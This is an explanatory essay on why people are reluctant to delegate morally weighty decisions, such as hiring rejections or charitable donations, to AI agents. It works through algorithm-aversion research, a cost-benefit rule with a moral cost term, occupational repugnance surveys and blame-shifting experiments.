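# Moral Discomfort and the Delegation of Decisions to AI Agents

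## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI agent, and why people hesitate

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks or makes decisions on someone's behalf, with limited step-by-step direction. Agents already book travel, make online payments and negotiate purchases. But many people are reluctant to delegate decisions that affect somebody's job, money or welfare, and some remain reluctant even if they assume the agent would decide better than a person. Psychologists noted a similar distrust of statistical formulas in the 1950s. Economists and marketing researchers have since studied this reluctance and disagree about how strong it is.

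Suppose a manager has 300 applications for one job. An AI agent can read every file, compare it with the job description and send out 280 rejections before she opens one. Even if the firm's records suggest that the agent chooses about as well as she does, she may not want to use it. She may doubt the records, think that a person who loses a chance at a job is owed a human reader, dread having to answer for a rejection she never looked at, or worry about what her colleagues would think of her. Better records would resolve only the first of these concerns.

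### Advice, override and full delegation

The manager can delegate to different degrees. She can take advice, which means having the agent rank the files and then deciding for herself. She can delegate with an override, which is the power to change or reject the agent's decision before it takes effect. In that case, the agent queues the rejections to go out on Friday unless she pulls some of them first. Or she can delegate fully and let the rejections go out as soon as the agent has made them. If she takes advice and then does nothing, nobody is turned away, but if she never gets round to using an override, everybody in the queue is turned away, as they would be under full delegation.

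Most research on trust in machines has dealt with advice. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, point out that handing over a whole task is different because the system may also plan and carry out the steps. In written answers about everyday scenarios, the 289 American adults they surveyed often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while a person kept the final say.

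Keeping the final decision can lead to worse results, at least in one setting. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI adviser that proposed moves, one that criticised the player's own moves, or a delegate that played for them. The adviser was preferred by 44% and the delegate by 19%, but groups' joint gains rose significantly only when the delegate was available. Players with the other two kept changing or ignoring good suggestions. But the game was stylised, and the AI played it better than people did. Overrides are more useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, cites a study of loan evaluation in which people improved on the algorithm when they corrected its bad recommendations.

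### The decision-maker and the affected person

The decision-maker is the person or firm that chooses whether to delegate, and the affected person is the one who bears the result, such as an applicant, customer or borrower. Someone who lets an agent book her own holiday is both. In hiring, the two roles belong to different parties, who may want different things. Irlenbusch describes managers who kept hiring decisions away from a more efficient algorithm because they overrated their own skill as recruiters. He also describes a field experiment in which women became much more likely, relative to men, to finish a job application once they knew that AI would assess it.

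The people affected by these decisions do not all lean the same way. The economist Martin Abel found that workers saw AI evaluation of their work as less fair and less transparent than evaluation by a person. Readers therefore learn little from a report that people are uneasy about AI in hiring unless they know which people, and what those people expected from a human evaluator.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

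Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines it more loosely, as any conscious or unconscious reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations, which would also include a manager's rejection of a bad algorithm.

The idea of algorithm aversion goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies showed statistical formulas beating human judges, a result the experts concerned did not believe. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the idea and found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other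 people.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues note that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although most of its participants who had not seen the algorithm's forecasts chose to rely on it. The preference for algorithms that Logg and colleagues found weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so some apparent aversion to machines may be overconfidence. Jackson Lu of MIT and his co-authors pooled 163 studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. When either condition fails, people prefer the human, and this preference is stronger.

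People are more reluctant to use AI when they delegate decisions to it. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 results from two decades of experiments and finds a small average preference for humans over AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. According to its results file, *Descriptive Statistics*, the preference was 0.28 standard deviations when the AI had extensive autonomy and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it had limited autonomy. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also finds a small and shrinking reluctance across 287 results. But the studies behind the Zehnle figures stop in 2023, before today's agents existed, and the "autonomous" system in them was often a few lines of description on a screen.

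### A rule for the decision

A simple inequality keeps the different reasons for hesitating apart. The decision-maker delegates if

$$(V_A - C_A) - m > V_H - C_H$$

Here $V_A$ is the value to her of the agent's decision, and $C_A$ is the cost of using the agent, including the time spent setting it up and checking on it. $V_H$ and $C_H$ are the same quantities for a human decision. The moral cost, $m$, is what she would give up, in money or convenience, to avoid a choice that feels wrong.

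The inequality above follows from a model that the economists Levitt and List (2007) use in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* to explain why people pass up money to behave decently. They write a person's utility from an action as the sum of a wealth part, $W$, and a moral part, $M$. Delegating is better than deciding in person if $M_A + W_A > M_H + W_H$, where $A$ stands for the agent and $H$ for the human. If $W$ is value minus cost and $m$ is $M_H - M_A$, this gives the inequality above. So $m$ is the difference between two moral payoffs, and the human's payoff may include a burden from deciding in person.

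As an invented example, suppose the manager needs twelve minutes per file and her time is worth $50 an hour, so reading 300 files costs $3,000. If the agent costs $100 and chooses equally well, she delegates when her moral cost is below $2,900, a little under $10 per applicant. If she comes to believe that the agent's choices would be worth $2,000 less to the firm, the threshold drops to $900 because her estimate of $V_A$ has fallen, even though her moral cost is the same.

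For many decisions, $m$ is positive. In Levitt and List's model, the moral burden of an action grows with the harm it does to others, the strength of the social norm against it, and the scrutiny it attracts. A manager who would let an agent reject applicants for a summer job might refuse if the local paper were likely to write about it.

The value of $m$ can also be negative. Turning down 280 people is unpleasant, and delegating to an agent spares the manager from doing it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, in which people facing a real moral decision handed it over more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. This fits a wish for responsibility shifting, which means delegating in order to feel, or be held, less responsible for the outcome. When $m$ is negative, a manager might delegate to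 an agent that makes slightly worse decisions than she does.

The moral discomfort $m$ can also be too large for any saving to outweigh. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about AI in 940 occupations. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when respondents imagined an AI that did the job better and more cheaply, but it did not change for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The survey can't establish whether $m$ is unlimited in those cases. Respondents were offered nothing to change their minds and gave up nothing by refusing, so they could have given the same answer whether $m$ was a thousand dollars or infinite.

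Much also depends on whether the manager feels $m$ for every applicant or only once, when she installs the agent. If she feels it for every applicant, it grows with the number of applications just as the savings do, and the choice is no easier for a big employer than for a small one. If she feels it once, the savings from enough applications will outweigh it. Levitt and List expect money to gain weight relative to moral concerns as the stakes rise, but they allow for exceptions because higher stakes can also mean more harm.

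Readers may find it uncomfortable that every term in the rule concerns only the decision-maker. An applicant's objection matters only if it lowers $V_A$ because good candidates stop applying, or raises $m$ because the manager feels bad on the applicant's behalf or fears a complaint. A firm with a small $m$ can therefore delegate a decision that most of the affected people dislike.

### Four sources of hesitation

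A performance doubt is an objection that would disappear if someone showed that the AI does the job better. It belongs in $V_A$ and is not, strictly speaking, a moral objection, though people often voice it as one. An objection on principle remains even if we assume the AI does the job better and more cheaply, so it belongs in $m$.

Responsibility can raise or lower $m$, because some people want to shed it and others want to keep it. The wish to keep it may have little to do with AI. A manager who wants to keep responsibility for rejecting applicants would not let her deputy reject them either. Irlenbusch cites experiments in which participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when those agents were demonstrably superior.

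People may hesitate to delegate a decision to an AI agent because they expect others to judge them for it. Earlier work cited by Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A manager who expects that reaction has a reason to read the files herself, even if she sees nothing wrong with letting the agent do it.

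All of these can change. People learn about $V_A$ from results. Repetition may also lower $m$ even if they learn nothing, and this fall in reluctance is called habituation. Learning and habituation look alike from outside, because in both cases a manager who refused to delegate in January does so in June.

### What people say and what they do

A stated preference is what people say they would choose, while a revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences. The two can differ widely, and studies of AI agents mix them freely.

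In an opinion survey, respondents say what they think of AI in hiring, and their answers have no consequences for them. A hypothetical scenario is more specific ("imagine that you are the manager"), but the answers still have no consequences. In a paid experiment, the choice changes how much money somebody gets, so the researcher can see whether people will give up money to act on a moral objection. Field data come from the decisions managers and customers make in ordinary business.

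How a study tests people's responses to AI can change what it finds. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as long on it and were as willing to pay to finish it. The participants' role in the decision also matters, as does whether real money is involved. In Hüholt and Szech's experiments, participants made decisions about a real donation themselves, whereas much of the earlier evidence that people want AI kept out of moral decisions came from imagined dilemmas.

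Paid experiments do not reliably give the true $m$, because participants know that a researcher is watching. Levitt and List argue that such scrutiny makes people behave better than they would unobserved. If delegating to a machine seems the less decent option, laboratory experiments will probably overstate people's reluctance to do it. Field data avoid much of this problem, but they are weak evidence of moral discomfort, because a manager who uses the agent may be following company policy, and one who does not may never have had access to it.

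The pooled evidence gives no usable figure for how much to discount what people say about AI. Of the 440 results in *Descriptive Statistics*, only 52 involved real incentives, 67 measured behaviour and 21 came from the field. Aversion to AI was somewhat weaker with incentives (0.16 standard deviations against 0.22) and in behaviour (0.14 against 0.23), and slightly stronger in the field (0.25 against 0.21), but none of these differences was statistically significant. *AI aversion or appreciation?* points the other way on behaviour, since the preference for AI, where it existed, was stronger in people's attitudes than in what they did.

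## Doubts about performance and objections on principle

An employer who learns that people dislike AI in hiring will want to know whether a better system would change their minds. Researchers often test this by asking respondents whether AI should do a job given what it can do today, then asking again on the assumption that it does the job better than people and costs less. They treat objections that disappear as doubts about performance and those that remain as objections on principle.

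In the rule for delegating, the new assumption increases the net gain from using the AI,

$$G = (V_A - C_A) - (V_H - C_H)$$

and leaves the moral cost $m$ as it was. A person accepts the AI when $G$ is larger than $m$, so someone who accepts it may still have a moral objection.

Suppose the manager with 300 applications has a moral cost of $500 and believes the agent would gain her nothing, so she refuses to use it. If a researcher tells her to assume a gain of $1,000, she accepts, and the researcher records a performance doubt even though her $500 objection remains. The opposite error, recording an objection on principle when the respondent only doubts performance, happens when she refuses the second time only because she can't believe an AI could be that good.

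### A survey of 940 occupations

*Performance or Principle* (2025), a Harvard survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, measured support for automation under two assumptions about AI's abilities. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), 2,357 American adults each rated ten random occupations, for a total of 23,570 ratings. Respondents read each occupation's title and description from O*NET, the US government's occupational database. They said whether AI with its current abilities should assist the workers, and whether it should fully automate their core tasks. They then imagined an AI that outperformed people at those tasks for much less money, and answered again. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

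Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Respondents rated seven statements, one of them about feeling betrayed on learning that the job involved AI, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as repugnant if the 95% confidence interval for its average score lay entirely above 4, the neutral midpoint. According to the paper's abstract, which the Market Design blog reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), 12% of occupations remained off-limits. They included caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. The blog post also lists the extremes:

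| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance to AI comes from performance concerns, but their figures support a weaker claim. At the start, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. With a better and cheaper AI, 28% of all occupations gained majority support, or two in five of those that had lacked it. The other 42% still lacked it. Since only 12% of occupations counted as repugnant, that leaves roughly 30% in which a majority did not support a superior AI taking over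 the job, but people did not clearly call it wrong.

The number of occupations classed as repugnant also depends on the size of the survey. Each occupation received about 25 ratings. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.75 points (an assumption for illustration), an occupation would have needed an average score of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. With more respondents, the confidence intervals would narrow and some occupations in the undecided middle would join the repugnant group.

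Some of the objections that remain after the second question may not be matters of principle. A respondent who imagines a better and cheaper AI can still object because it would put people out of work, which is a worry about consequences. According to the abstract, the occupations where people resisted AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers. People may be protecting good jobs, though the pattern has other possible explanations.

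Researchers who study autonomous weapons face the same problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, measures opposition on principle by asking, for example, whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper warns that such questions are poorly suited to detecting opposition that depends on results. To detect it, researchers would need to vary the expected performance, legality and civilian harm in the question. Friis and Riley would similarly need to vary what happens to the workers.

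The phrase "outperforms humans" may change people's view of the AI's morality as well as its competence. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) explores whether people infer that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. If they do, some of the increase from 30% to 58% comes from people whose moral worries shrank along with their practical ones.

These ratings don't measure what people would do. Most respondents will never decide whether a school employs a human psychologist. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists school psychologists and fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is already capable but people reject it. Employers' actual choices about using AI in those jobs would be more informative than further ratings.

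People may also accept AI for some tasks in a job and reject it for others. Downes and her colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the lecture, because the result wouldn't be her own contribution. A marketer accepted AI infographics but not AI pictures of products for sale. The hiring manager could likewise be happy for an agent to schedule interviews but appalled at letting it send rejections, and a single score for "human resources manager" would show neither reaction.

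### Opponents who say that nothing would change their minds

Researchers can also ask opponents directly what would change their minds, as Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines four studies. They use "moralize" to mean seeing something as a matter of right and wrong and not just of usefulness.

Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* summarizes research that began with an analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was as common for AI as for genetically modified food and vaccines, and AI ranked above both. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines show how journalists wrote about AI, but they are weaker evidence of what readers thought, since readers may have found the moral language overdone.

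The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed each use. Most opponents said that greater benefits or smaller risks would not change their view, a response psychologists call consequence insensitivity. Most also considered a little of the practice no better than a lot, and thought it was wrong everywhere. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the pattern held for only three of four uses: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

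"Most opponents" can be a small part of the public. If just over half of the opponents would not change their minds, they make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and about 22% for the most opposed.

People who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose others. Statistically, a single underlying attitude explained opposition to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions better than separate attitudes to each. This is compatible with the wide range of repugnance scores in the occupations survey, from 2.17 for file clerks to 5.91 for clergy, because the single attitude concerns differences between people, not between jobs. Someone who dislikes AI more than her neighbour does can still agree with him that an AI priest is worse than an AI file clerk.

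Michael Inzlicht, one of the co-authors, argues in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in June, that moralization makes people ignore evidence. The survey answers alone can't establish that, because respondents only imagined the evidence. "Nothing would change my mind" is a stated preference about a future opinion. It is easy to say, and to many people it probably sounds more honourable than "I might come round." Some respondents may also have doubted that any real proof could be as good as the imagined one.

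Moralizers also usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. The summary on Marginal Revolution treats these reasons as cover for a feeling. This may often be right, but some of the reasons may be sincere. Suppose someone opposes AI art because it takes income from illustrators. Her reason is practical, but proof that AI art is safe and pleases its buyers would not answer it. The survey would record her as unmoved by benefits, although she might change her mind if the illustrators were paid.

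The fourth study is better evidence because it measured behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI benefited them. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used the AI 42% less. They gave up a benefit to avoid it, so at least some of them really did object to it on moral grounds.

This still doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the refusal. People who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or less trust in its answers, and either would reduce their use of it. The result also doesn't show that people with moral objections would refuse AI however large the benefit. A 42% reduction leaves a good deal of use. Many people with strong objections may have used AI when the benefit was large enough, or some may have refused every time while others used it as usual. The task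 also involved using a tool for oneself, and a person who avoids AI for her own work could feel more strongly, or less, about using it to reject an applicant.

### Why a machine's decision can seem wrong

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making moral decisions partly because machines seemed unable to fully think or feel, and they still objected when the decisions had good outcomes. Limiting the machine to advice was one of the changes that showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

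That was four years before ChatGPT, but chatbots that talk fluently about feelings seem to have changed people's view of machine minds very little. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including AI systems. They placed the AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and they thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

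If people see so little mind in any AI, mindlessness alone can't explain why they accept some uses and reject others. Mindlessness must matter more in some jobs. People don't need a filing clerk to feel compassion, but many want it from a therapist or a judge.

Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels (2022) offer a different explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise a measured outcome, and that people object to maximising in moral choices. In hiring, a manager may have promised an interview to every internal candidate. An agent that picks whoever has the highest predicted sales would not take that promise into account unless somebody had written it into the instructions.

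In one of Dietvorst and Bartels's studies, participants also objected to human employees making moral trade-offs if the employees had been trained to maximise outcomes. This suggests that some apparent objections to AI are objections to this way of making decisions. A firm could address them by giving the agent rules that it must not break, but a human manager who ranks applicants by a single number would face the same complaint.

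*A moral Turing test* reports similar results. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the language models'. But they agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whatever their actual source. They also tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected it from an AI.

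So telling people that an AI agent wrote something can do harm even when the content does not. Applicants may think less of a rejection letter once they know an agent wrote it, even if it is as good as a manager's. Improving the letters would not fix this, so it looks like an objection on principle, but many applicants might never notice that an agent wrote their letter if nobody told them.

A third line of research concerns individuality. In *Machines and Your Morals*, published as *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon study whether people would accept AI systems that score a person's moral character. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* adds that the scenarios were abstract and did not cover specific settings such as job applications. An applicant with an unusual career history may also feel too distinct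 to be judged by an agent that compares her file with thousands of others.

This objection is partly a performance doubt. Evidence that the agent reads unusual people well should reassure the applicant if she thinks it will misread her because she is unusual, but not if she wants another person to take an interest in her. The missing-mind objection divides in the same way, between people who think a machine without feelings will decide badly and people who think it should not decide at all. In both cases, only the second concern is an objection on principle.

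### Capability and personal treatment

In the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Jackson Lu and his co-authors explain much of this without a separate moral factor. Their framework has only two factors: how capable people think the AI is, and whether they want personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) reports that the pooled studies had more than 80,000 participants. It gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor even if the AI diagnoses more accurately, because they think medical decisions need someone to understand their circumstances. People readily use AI to forecast stock prices, which don't depend on their personal circumstances.

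The framework fits the top of the repugnance table well, since clergy, childcare workers and therapists all treat people as individuals. It fits administrative law judges less well, because a judge should apply the same rules to everyone. It hardly fits athletes, because spectators don't need personal treatment from them. People presumably watch sports to see what a human body can do, which a faster machine can't show them. Answers to a question about whether a job should stay "off-limits to machines" will reflect that view too, although it has little to do with harm or fairness.

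The meta-analysis also found that people liked AI more in countries with low unemployment, and less in countries with higher levels of education and internet use. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, since rich and poor countries differ in many ways at once. But the unemployment result is what we would expect if some people dislike AI because of what it could do to their jobs. Proof that the AI works well might even increase that kind of dislike.

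A broader survey suggests that moral concerns, as well as practical ones, affect how acceptable people find uses of AI. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide criminal sentences. For 12 of these uses, each participant marked whether the use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was. Together, the five qualities predicted average acceptability very accurately.

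A better AI could change the risks and benefits, but dishonesty, unnaturalness and lost accountability could remain however good it became. An earlier German survey of 71 scenarios, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, found that perceived risks and benefits explained most of the variation in how people valued AI, with benefits counting for more. But its scenarios were mainly about what AI might do and achieve, and less about whether it is acceptable for people to use it in particular ways.

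The same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability of each use, so someone who already dislikes AI companions may tick "unnatural" to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues tried to limit this by building a second measure that balanced the ratings of people who accepted a use against those of people who rejected it. This makes it harder for one side's dislike to drive the results, but it cannot show which of the five concerns evidence would change. To find that out, the researchers would have to change the facts about a use and ask people to rate it again.

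### Enforcing a rule and making a judgement

People who reject AI as a moral judge may accept it as a moral enforcer. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, study what they call moral compliance, meaning upholding rules that others have already set. In one of their examples, a clothing company has banned forced labour from its supply chain. An AI in a compliance role would check suppliers' records against the ban, but would not decide whether forced labour is wrong.

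Across five studies, consumers rated AI more favourably than human agents in such roles because they saw no ulterior motives in it. A human compliance officer may have friends in the sales department or a bonus that depends on a cheap supplier, whereas people assume that a machine wants nothing. The lack of feelings that, in Bigman and Gray's explanation, disqualifies a machine as a judge becomes an advantage when the job is to enforce a rule against people who want an exception.

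The result also fits Dietvorst and Bartels, because an agent that enforces a rule does not weigh one outcome against another. It therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct, but it suggests that people could react very differently to the same AI depending on how a firm describes its work. They will probably prefer an agent that enforces a rule by turning away applicants without a required nursing licence to one that makes a judgement by choosing among 40 licensed nurses.

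In practice, it is hard to separate enforcing a rule from making moral judgements. An agent that enforces a ban on forced labour will meet cases that the ban's writers did not foresee, such as a supplier that keeps workers' passports "for safekeeping". If the agent decides whether that breaks the rule, it is making a moral judgement, though consumers may still trust it as an enforcer. The studies measured the opinions of consumers looking on, and a supplier that lost its contract might consider the agent less impartial than they did.

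People make a similar distinction in their own lives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers, fitted to each participant's own values, replied. One recommended the option those values favoured, one gave reasons based on them, and one did both. Participants then chose which adviser, if any, to use for new tasks.

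Participants chose none of the advisers 12% of the time when deciding which to consult, and 38% of the time when deciding which to let act on their behalf. Each participant had an adviser that agreed with both her likely decision and her reasons, so matching someone's values was not always enough to earn permission to act.

The increase from 12% to 38% may partly reflect doubts about performance rather than objections on principle, because a mistake does more harm when nobody can stop it. A user can ignore bad advice, but she can't easily take back a message that an agent has already sent to her boss. A reliable agent or an override might therefore reduce some of the extra reluctance. The tasks were also hypothetical, and 62% of choices still allowed some adviser to act. The greater readiness to delegate to an AI in Hüholt and Szech's experiments is also hard to explain if people's main feeling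 about machines and morality is disapproval.

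## How delegation moves responsibility and blame

People delegated unpleasant decisions to escape blame long before they could delegate to a machine. A company in trouble may bring in an interim manager who makes the layoffs, draws the resentment, and then leaves. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a consultancy that advertised that the client's next permanent leaders could take over "untainted" by ill feeling. Relief from blame can make the moral cost $m$ negative, and it may help to explain the results of Hüholt and Szech's experiments.

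### Delegating to another person

Economists often study selfishness with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides some money and the others have to accept what they get. Bartling and Fischbacher added a delegate and a way to punish. Groups of four students shared 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The dictator could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to herself and the delegate and one to each of the two receivers. She could also leave the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. The computer then picked one of the receivers, who could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

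Receivers mostly punished whoever had made the choice. When a delegate chose the unfair split, they took points mainly from him and very few from the dictator, although she had known that he would gain as much from that split as she would. About 40% of delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, against 5 points for choosing the fair split herself. Choosing the unfair split herself brought 9 points but also the punishment, which left delegating as the most profitable of the three options.

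Dictators delegated three times as often when receivers could punish them as when they could not, so avoiding punishment was a strong motive. In a version with ten rounds, receivers never learned to punish delegating dictators more, and dictators delegated more as the game went on.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility, which is how much a player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Receivers took more points from players who raised it more. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind the player's intentions seemed. But it did not fully explain blame, because dictators who could delegate only to a computerised die escaped less of the blame than those with a human delegate. The die picked the unfair split 40% of the time, the same odds as with a human, and delegating to it still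 shifted some of the blame.

Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that dictators escaped some punishment even when they acted through an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary attracted extra punishment for making this choice, but not for starting a random draw. People seem to blame whoever appears to choose. It is hard to say how much they would blame an AI agent. An agent compares options and picks one, as a human delegate does, but it has no money to lose, so a receiver cannot punish it.

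### Delegating a donation to an AI

Hüholt and Szech asked each participant to decide where a real donation would go, a choice with no right answer and no personal gain. Five dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and seven dollars to Helen Keller International would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. If the participant did nothing for 20 seconds, the malaria charity got the money. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

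Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant, whose own choice would then count, and others could delegate it to an AI. Those who delegated never learned which charity received the money. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people like the human delegate.

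In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, with representative samples of Germans and Americans, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to another participant. Some participants may have avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans, telling some of them that the other person had already decided and would have nothing more to do. Of those told this, 11.6% delegated, compared with 11% of those who had a human delegate but were not told this and 18.6% of those who had an AI delegate.

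Most participants did not delegate to anyone. Even with an AI available, 83% of people in the first experiment and 72% in the second made the choice themselves. More people were willing to delegate to an AI than to a stranger, but the experiments don't show whether people would prefer an AI to a trusted colleague or to somebody who knows about charities.

Participants earned nothing from the donation and could delegate with one click, so saving time or money can explain little of why they delegated. Those who did either expected the AI to choose better or wanted to avoid making the choice. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy.

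Delegators also reported less responsibility than people who decided for themselves, and Hüholt and Szech report a larger reduction with AI than with a human delegate. Their regression supports a weaker claim, because people who delegated to an AI rated their responsibility at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, close to the 3.2 for people who delegated to another participant. The reduction looks larger for AI mainly because people who turned down the AI felt more responsible (4.1) than people who turned down a human delegate (4.0). That could happen simply because more of the people who cared less about being responsible chose the AI, so those who still decided for themselves were more conscientious on average.

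The second experiment also compared real donations with imagined ones:

| Decision | Delegated to AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Imagined donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Hüholt and Szech expected people to delegate more when decisions had real consequences. Real consequences increased delegation to AI but reduced delegation to people. The researchers suggest that when people consider handing a serious decision to another person, they think that if a human is going to decide, it should be them. Delegating to an AI may not prompt that thought, because it seems like a different way of deciding. A survey with imagined decisions would have found a gap of about five percentage points between delegation to AI and delegation to people, but the gap in real decisions was about fourteen.

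### Believing that the machine knows better

In the first experiment, participants explained their choice in their own words. Of the 27 people who delegated to another participant, 12 mentioned handing over responsibility and only one said that the other person would decide better. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said that it would make a better decision and 13 mentioned responsibility. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. The AI gave people a reason to delegate that was easier to admit than avoiding responsibility, although they knew nothing about it and it was only copying other participants.

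Everyone in the second experiment rated statements about AI's ability to make such decisions, including "AI can make good moral decisions," on a scale from 1 to 5. People who could delegate only to another participant gave an average rating of 2.47, whether the donation was real or imagined. People who could delegate to an AI gave an average of 2.63 when the donation was imagined and 2.81 when it was real. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the groups should have held similar opinions beforehand.

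Hüholt and Szech interpret the increase as a self-serving belief, in which people who face a real and difficult choice persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it so that they can delegate with a clear conscience. They compare this to "moral wiggle room", ambiguity that lets people behave selfishly without admitting it to themselves. The interpretation is plausible, but the effect of real stakes is small, at 0.18 points, and could also have a more innocent cause. People who may really hand a decision to an AI have a reason to think harder about what AI can do, and some may sincerely conclude that it can do more than they had assumed.

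All three averages lie below 3, the middle of the scale, so participants as a group were still sceptical of AI's moral ability. According to the regression, people who delegated to the AI rated it at about 3.5 on average, while those who could have delegated but declined rated it at about 2.4. We can't infer from this gap whether trusting the AI led people to delegate or delegating led them to trust it.

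Other evidence makes the self-serving account more likely. Hüholt and Szech cite Dong and Bocian (2024), who found that when a person and an AI share a decision and the person does something wrong, people hold the AI more responsible if they were the wrongdoer than if somebody else was. If people were only applying a general belief that AI is responsible for its decisions, their judgment would not depend on who did wrong.

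Such beliefs could also make people less likely to override an agent. A manager who wants to believe that an agent chose the right applicants has little reason to look for its mistakes. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which people left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. In her dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) also studied when people ask an AI to explain a moral decision. Most people asked, but those keen to defend their existing views asked less often, especially when the AI had disagreed with them.

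### The moral cost of cheating through a machine

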